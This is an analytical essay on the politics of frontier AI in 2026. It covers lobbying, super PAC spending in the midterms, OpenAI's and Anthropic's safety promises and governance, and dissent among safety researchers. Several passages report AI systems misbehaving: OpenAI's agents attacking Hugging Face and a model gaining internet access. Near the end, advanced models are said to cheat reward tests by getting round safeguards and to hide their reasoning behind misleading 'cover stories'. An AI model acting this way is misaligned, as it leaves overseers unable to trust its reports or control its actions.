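Two months after OpenAI's reversal in Illinois, it and Anthropic backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. In July OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI's choice suggests that its support for audits in Illinois depended partly on the alternatives there. Anthropic chose the version that would cost it more, which counts in its favour, although its rivals would have had to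 pay for the same tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree about the dangers of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards after release. This is a real safety problem, but both companies mainly sell access to models whose weights they keep private, so restrictions on open models would also hurt their competitors. Concern for safety and commercial interest would each lead the companies to give this warning, so it isn't evidence of which one motivates them.

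Records of private lobbying would be better evidence of companies' motives than public statements. If Illinois lawmakers disclosed who drew each "red line" in the talks over SB 315, outsiders could see whether OpenAI asked them to drop the rules on children, and whether Anthropic fought to keep them. A company that praised audits publicly while privately asking lawmakers to weaken them would be trying to protect its reputation, while one that defended audits in private, where it would get no credit, would be more likely to believe in them.

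Another useful test would be how companies respond to bills that have a good chance of passing and would hurt them more than their rivals. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would make AI developers liable for more of the harm they cause. If Anthropic endorsed such a bill when its own products posed the greatest risk of lawsuits, a wish to burden competitors could not easily explain the endorsement. OpenAI could take a comparable step by supporting strict liability for chatbots that harm children.

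## How much money and expertise decide AI policy

AI companies and their investors lobby officials, supply information that officials rely on, and spend money on elections. A company that wants a weak law may still fail to get one, and the size of these efforts doesn't show how well they work. To show influence, someone has to find a decision that would have gone differently without these efforts.

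### Lobbying

In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 people in 2022. They wrote the report for Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November 2026.

The count comes from the reports that lobbyists have to file with the House of Representatives. It includes anyone who mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once during the year, and about 90% of them mentioned AI. The method misses some lobbying, because a person who worked on data centres might have written only "energy infrastructure". It also counts a tax lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as someone who worked only on AI. If the average person on the list spent 5% of their time on AI (an invented figure), the 3,570 lobbyists would have done the work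 of about 180 full-time ones.

Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. By this measure, AI lobbying grew from 1,672 pairings in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairings, so officials probably heard far more from business than from unions, universities and advocacy groups.

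But businesses want different things. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). The top 31 organizations also include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A hospital that buys an AI system and the company that sells it may want opposite rules about who pays when it fails, yet the count adds their lobbyists together. Companies can also oppose each other on one issue and work together on another. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed competing safety bills, but both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025.

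Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". A count of lobbyists can't establish that, because companies hire lobbyists when Congress starts to consider rules, so the number would rise even if lobbying achieved nothing. Several of the largest companies also asked Congress unsuccessfully to override state AI laws in 2025, though blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Lobbying could explain the lack of a federal AI law, but so could party conflict and President Trump's opposition to regulation.

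Changes to particular bills are better evidence. New York lawmakers reportedly dropped the RAISE Act's audit requirement because of industry opposition, and the sponsor of Illinois's SB 315 said that "red lines" in negotiations had affected her choice of bill. These cases link pressure to specific decisions, though lawmakers may have had other reasons for them.

### Information and expertise

A frontier developer knows more about its own models than any government agency does. If officials depend on the company for facts, it may be able to influence a rule by choosing what to tell them. Two studies published in 2026 looked for this kind of influence, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

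*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" that can help an industry capture its regulators, such as lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. Most involved either attempts to influence public debate or ways around laws on subjects such as privacy and copyright. The most common argument used to justify these practices was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

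Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports published around four events: the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection of articles about regulation and capture that researchers had put together. The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones.

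The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and before discussing it, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

Birhane and colleagues give a useful catalogue of companies' methods, but it doesn't show how often companies use them, because reporters rarely learn about private meetings. An executive's claim that a rule would slow innovation may be true, and if so, making it is ordinary participation in politics. The researchers say their results can't link any of these methods to what regulators eventually did.

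In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the written comments that anyone can submit when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. The researchers gathered comments from 40 AI dockets, the public files that agencies open for each proposal or request. They excluded 10,452 comments under two pages long, along with duplicates and mass-produced letters, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

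Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organization. In comments of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, compared with nine for civil society groups and nearly ten for universities. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited about two-thirds more sources than businesses and more than three times as many legal ones. Some of the industry's evidence may therefore reach regulators through its associations.

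These results count against one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer. But the number of citations is a poor measure of what a frontier developer knows. If OpenAI disclosed how often its agents had escaped from test environments, its comment to the agency could be very important without citing anything. The business category also includes many companies that don't develop frontier models.

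Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether comments changed any rules, because many of the dockets hadn't led to a rule. They review earlier research on other subjects, which has mixed findings. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies referred to comments, they didn't change the binding text.

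The two studies are compatible, because a company can make its case to reporters or in a private meeting and still send the agency a comment with little evidence. If AI companies have an advantage over other groups, it may come more from their access to officials and the facts they keep to themselves than from the evidence they submit in public. Neither study shows that such an advantage has changed a rule. To show that, researchers would need to follow a rule from first draft to final version and compare each change with what companies had asked for, including in private.

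### Who paid for the election campaigns

Two networks of super PACs led the AI industry's spending on the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which campaigns for a single national framework, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

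Some of the Leading the Future network's spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it, and supports stronger safeguards. It has a central nonprofit, Public First Action, and three associated super PACs. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same super PAC more than $2 million. The OpenAI employees who donated were helping to oppose a network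 that their company's president funded.

### Anthropic's gifts and their conditions

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), like many other reports, presented the gift as election money. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First, because politicians and donors thought it had more money for campaigns than it did.

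In July the company gave another $20 million. This time Anthropic (2026) said openly that the group could not use either gift to help or hurt a candidate at any level of government.

The gifts may still have helped candidates indirectly. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may take part in elections as long as this isn't its main activity. In practice, that usually means spending less than half its money on them. Suppose such a group has $10 million that it may spend on anything. It can put just under $5 million into elections. If a donor adds $20 million for public education only, the group has $30 million in total and its limit rises to just under $15 million. It can now spend the whole of the original $10 million on elections, although none of the new gift goes to a campaign. (These sums are invented.)

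Axios reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats in the second quarter of 2026. Whether the nonprofit needed Anthropic's gift to do this depends on how much it received from other donors.

Anthropic can also support candidates directly through AnthroPAC, which it set up in April. Employees fund the PAC with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) says the PAC will give to both parties.

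### What the spending totals count

Published figures for AI money in the midterms range from about $50 million to more than $200 million, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks on primaries alone |
| $63 million | Public First's own total, probably including work outside federal races |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs for or against candidates for 68 House and Senate seats |
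| $110 million | A broader total, probably including work outside federal races |
| Over $200 million | Money the two networks said they had raised by the summer |
| $250 million | Federal election spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The $79 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It covers independent expenditures, which is money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Super PACs have to report this spending to the Federal Election Commission. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) attributes $170.5 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $79 million for AI.

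The tracker can't have counted all of Public First's $63 million. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by June, according to WYSU (2026), and it spent about $10 million more on the general election. That leaves at most about $45 million of the tracker's $79 million for Public First and everyone else. The remaining $18 million or more of Public First's money probably went to things like issue advertising. One Public First Action advertisement praised Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. It may not have counted as election spending because it didn't tell people how to vote.

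The $110 million total is also too large to be a count of the same expenditures. Some of the difference could be spending on state politics, which a count of House and Senate races leaves out. Leading the Future, for instance, funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) bases its figure of more than $200 million on the networks' own fundraising totals. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Neither total shows how much the groups spent on candidates. Of Public First Action's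 money, $40 million eventually came from Anthropic's restricted gifts.

### The New York primary

The networks fought their most expensive battle in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers part of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to enter Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

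Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Public First and other AI-focused groups together spent nearly $19 million in his favour, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

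It is hard to tell whether Leading the Future's spending made Bores lose the race. AI groups spent more than twice as much for him as against him. Lasher was already the favourite, and he had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Even if the attacks decided the race, the seat went to another supporter of AI regulation. The spending also made AI a more prominent issue, as Bores later told The Intercept.

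The campaign may have been aimed partly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend money partly to send signals. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill that the industry dislikes. But that legislator would also have seen Public First spend millions defending Bores, and seen Lasher win with a similar policy. If the threat worked, its effect would be hard to measure, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced.

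### Why win rates in safe seats say little

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, was a model for the AI networks. It raised a huge sum to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties. Political groups like to advertise how many of their candidates won, and after the midterms a Fairshake spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) groups those races by how close they were expected to be. Its count differs slightly from the spokesman's. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported the losing side.

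A group could get a similar record without influencing any race. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it backs 80 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance, and that its money changes nothing. It can expect about 78 wins in the safe races and 5 in the close ones, a success rate of about 93%.

Claims about individual races can be just as misleading. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, lost his Ohio seat in 2024. Two years later the industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate, and he won. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, called his win the industry's greatest blow of the night. The two results suggest that other influences, such as how voters felt about each party, can easily outweigh very heavy spending.

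Donors may still have good reasons to support a candidate who is sure to win. AI companies and executives gave about $109,000 to Mike Johnson and $104,000 to Hakeem Jeffries, the two parties' leaders in the House, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*. Both men held safe seats, so the donors probably hoped for goodwill or access.

A seat that is safe for a party can still have a close primary, where money may matter more because fewer people vote and the candidates are often less well known. In March, Leading the Future supported three Republicans in House primaries in Texas and North Carolina with at least $500,000 each. All three won, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) judged that their districts all but guaranteed them seats in Congress. They might have won without the help, but a primary like this gives a super PAC a real chance to choose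 a member of Congress.

Even then, a victory may reveal little about what voters think of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups ran advertisements in the Illinois primaries that month that only occasionally alluded to their industries. The advertisements mostly promised to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies. A voter persuaded by such an advertisement wasn't voting for lighter regulation.

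### The November results

After the primaries, the AI networks became much more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared federal spending records with independent ratings of how close each race was, and found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

This doesn't mean that the other 95% went to certain winners. The two networks had already spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly competitive ones, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. But they largely stayed out of the races that would decide which party controlled Congress. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, when its network still had tens of millions of dollars in cash. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become, as people grew angry about data centres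 and worried about their jobs.

The final share was probably a little higher than 5%. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. That alone is about 6% of the $79 million total, and it was the most the AI industry spent on any competitive general election race. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

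Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped shape important races. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

That claim needs some caution, because most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost. If Republicans backed by Public First did badly too, voters were probably reacting more to the party than to a candidate's position on AI safety. People can also oppose a data centre over electricity bills without having any opinion about audits of frontier models. In a pre-election Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked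 only 29th out of 39.

Some of the more dramatic headlines about the election results are mainly about cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Cryptocurrency groups supplied more than two-thirds of the combined money, including the $64 million in Ohio, so these losses are a poor measure of how AI groups did.

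Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, more than twice what it had spent against Bores.

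## Whether companies keep safety promises that become costly

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so often the only limits on developers are their own promises. The case for working with the companies depends on their keeping those promises even when it is expensive. As with support for a bill, a promise that is easy to keep is weak evidence of a company's motives.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

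In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power that AI runs on. Chips used for this research couldn't train or run products, so keeping the promise would have slowed the company's commercial work.

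The wording was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 (an invented figure). The team might have expected 20,000 of them for all four years, or only 5,000 if the 20% was a total to be spread over the period. One person familiar with the team's work said its members never learned which reading was right. On either reading, the promise covered only the compute OpenAI already had, so it would have required a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI grew. If the company later had a million chips, 20,000 would be 2%.

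According to six people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never received anything close to 20%, and executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work.

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman wrote publicly that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and they emphasized testing models in development over theories about future ones. OpenAI could also have argued that it made the pledge to a research problem, not to one team, and that three of the four years remained. But neither argument explains why executives refused requests for far less than the promised amount.

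Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, competition for chips inside the company is a likelier cause of the shortage than the board crisis.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety measures those models required. Scaling means making models more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied this promise to model theft. The company wrote that if a model in training became capable enough to need stronger protection, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", a set of defences against criminals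 and other thieves who don't work for a government.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the most demanding measures, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a pause would cost Anthropic the most.

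The old promise could have been extremely expensive to keep. Anthropic expected that more capable models would need protection against theft by governments. The company's explanation (Anthropic, 2026) cites a study by the research organization RAND that found the highest standard of security is "currently not possible". Keeping the promise might therefore have meant stopping for years while competitors carried on.

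Anthropic gave two other reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

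Earlier versions had exceptions too. The 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, and Anthropic wrote in that policy that dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The 2025 exception was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Two and a half years after the first version, the behaviour of rivals was the main reason for the new policy.

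Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced a pause. The new policy requires Anthropic to report publicly every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some that it uses only internally. However, Anthropic sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

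Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before the promise required it to pause. It wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would stop while less careful developers went ahead. But people who had relied on the promise, perhaps when deciding to work there, lost the same protection as if the company had broken it. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

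### OpenAI's nonprofit board

A company can also try to bind itself by giving someone else the power to overrule its managers. OpenAI did this by putting a nonprofit board in charge of its business. In November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

The staff rebelled, Microsoft offered them jobs, and the board reinstated Altman within days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to dismiss him but then wrote that he deeply regretted it. Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

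Altman's return shows that the directors' legal authority gave them little leverage when the staff and the main supplier of computing power could leave together. If the board had held firm, it might have kept control of a company with few employees. His return doesn't prove that the company put profit ahead of safety, because the directors hadn't accused him of breaking a particular safety promise.

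Until October 2025, OpenAI capped what investors could earn, with any profit above the cap going to its nonprofit. It then replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, saying it needed to raise more money than the old structure allowed. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26% and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

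OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the change. It did remove the cap on profits, which no official insisted on keeping.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has presented its unusual structure as a way to protect its safety commitments from the stock market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The company's October 2026 filing divides control between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees.

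| Group | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect four of the seven directors | Manage the company or set its strategy |
| Co-founders, voting together | Elect three directors and win almost any other shareholder vote, with 50.1% | Choose the other four directors |
| Public shareholders | Share in the company's profits and sell their shares | Outvote the founders when most of them agree |
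| Business partners with non-voting shares, such as Amazon and Google | Share in the company's profits | Vote, except where the law requires it |

If the trustees thought Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they couldn't block the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management. They could, however, replace directors in the four board seats they control until a majority of the board was willing to stop or dismiss him. The founders couldn't outvote the trustees on those seats.

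However, the trust does not fully control one of the four seats that make up its majority. A board committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat and let the company's employees decide by a vote, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Without that seat, the trust can count on only three of the seven votes, so the decision in a serious dispute could fall to employees, many of whom own shares and whose counterparts at OpenAI sided with their chief executive.

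Public shareholders have far less power. The founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes but no right to profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter." They gain influence only if most of the founders can't agree, in which case the special share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the votes of ordinary shares. The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

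This makes it hard for outside investors to vote down an expensive safety measure, but the founders still have their own interest in profit. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the listing price of $83, although they have pledged to give most of it away.

Suppliers and lenders can also pressure Anthropic without holding any votes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. That is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Some of these suppliers and lenders are now shareholders too. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

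During a long pause, Anthropic would still be paying for leased computers while they brought in less revenue. It could probably afford a short pause, because the roughly $117 billion it raised in November would cover more than a quarter of the leases. The trust has not yet publicly fought Anthropic's managers over such a decision, and nobody knows whether it would win.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026. The first time was in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and it also put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new system for monitoring the riskiest work added about 20% to that work's computing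 costs, and that OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the increase on to customers.

OpenAI also set rules for future pauses. When the system raises an alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or test, according to Fortune (2026). Many jobs stayed on hold after the two weeks until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

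The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, one of which had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. An 11-day delay to a hypothetical product with $20 billion in annual sales would cost about $600 million in sales.

There is some evidence that conviction played a part. In early September, before the second pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped the whole industry would slow down. OpenAI has since said that it will argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

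Fear of liability explains the pauses at least as well. If OpenAI had kept training in a system that had just failed, it would have given Florida's lawyers evidence of recklessness. Political pressure was growing too, with the midterm elections weeks away.

Both pauses followed a specific and embarrassing failure. A company that stopped because of a worrying test result, before anything had gone wrong, would give better evidence of conviction. Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, but in November it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. No single accident forced that delay, but Anthropic announced it on the day Amodei published his plan for legislation, when looking responsible was especially useful.

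### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test because the company faced political pressure to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that AI wasn't yet reliable enough to run weapons without human control.

Because Anthropic kept the limits, it lost its federal work in February 2026 and received the supply-chain label. The label could do more damage than the lost work by scaring away private customers who also work for the military. Anthropic could probably have avoided both by accepting the government's terms.

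The company sued. A federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and closed the case. But in September the appeals panel left the label in place.

Conviction is the most plausible explanation for Anthropic's refusal. A company would be unlikely to choose a conflict with the federal government just to avoid lawsuits, though fear of lawsuits might make it cautious about weapons. Any gains Anthropic may have expected from its stand, such as the loyalty of its staff and the trust of other customers, were uncertain, and the punishment was severe.

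Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that the same leaders kept their commitment to refuse some military work. A company that refuses such work loses one group of customers and may frighten others, but it can keep building better models. During a pause of unknown length, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers. This pattern supports the view that companies will sacrifice a good deal for safety as long as doing so doesn't threaten the whole business.

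### Can anyone enforce a voluntary framework?

Some safety campaigners think people should give voluntary frameworks much less attention. A company's leaders write the framework, decide whether they have followed it and can change it whenever they like. The campaigners doubt that the public will punish a company that abandons its promises when a lot of money is at stake. Meta's AI business, for example, doesn't seem to have suffered from the company going without a framework for more than a year after Anthropic published its first.

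Anthropic's experience supports them. The change in February brought criticism, but the company didn't restore the promise. Nine months later, investors bought its shares in one of the largest stock-market listings ever. Williams and Freund think the old promise had some force, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

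Defenders of frameworks reply that governments have begun to require them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its own. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now adopted such policies, and say the policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. On this view, a promise that nobody could enforce in 2023 was useful because legislators later turned parts of it into law.

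The laws still let companies write one document to comply and keep their more ambitious promises in another. Anthropic has a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for its legal duties. OpenAI likewise has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside an older voluntary one, which OpenAI says may "go beyond current legal requirements".

California can seek a fine if a developer promises, in the document the law requires, to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test. But if the developer promises only in a voluntary document to stop training when a model fails, and later deletes that promise, the state probably has nothing to enforce. California's law was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and it didn't prevent the change.

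Legislators could close the gap only by deciding themselves when a developer must stop, or by giving that decision to someone outside the company. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic favours the second option, with third parties judging whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. Williams and Freund replied that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation, and Amodei did so later that year.

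## What safety researchers have done when they disagreed with their employers

When a company can rewrite its own safety promises, its employees are often the first to learn that one may not be kept. Economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two options for people who are unhappy with an organization. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. When someone leaves, the organization loses a worker, but its managers may not learn what was wrong. They do learn this from an objection, but they can ignore it. A believable threat to leave makes an objection harder to ignore, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and fewer critics remain.

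Leaving is fairly easy for AI researchers because rival companies compete to hire them. Many voice their disagreement before resigning. For example, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and David Robinson of OpenAI both signed a joint letter in July 2026 and had resigned by early October.

### Arguing inside the company

Outsiders rarely hear about a researcher's internal objection unless it fails. A researcher who persuades a manager to delay a release has less reason to resign and usually can't discuss the matter publicly. The public record therefore probably makes internal objections look less effective than they are.

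Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote in May 2024 that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", according to Fortune (2024). Executives had repeatedly refused his team's requests for chips. Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, said he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has also written that safety teams have to "sprint" to prevent new risks every few months.

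Employees can also find it hard to publish what they learn. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of very capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

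*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, gives the fullest account of recent arguments. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

They had two technical worries. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

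Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only limited access to their capabilities. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which is a good reason to doubt that this proposal would be enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while, as far as anyone at OpenAI knew, they were still inside the company.

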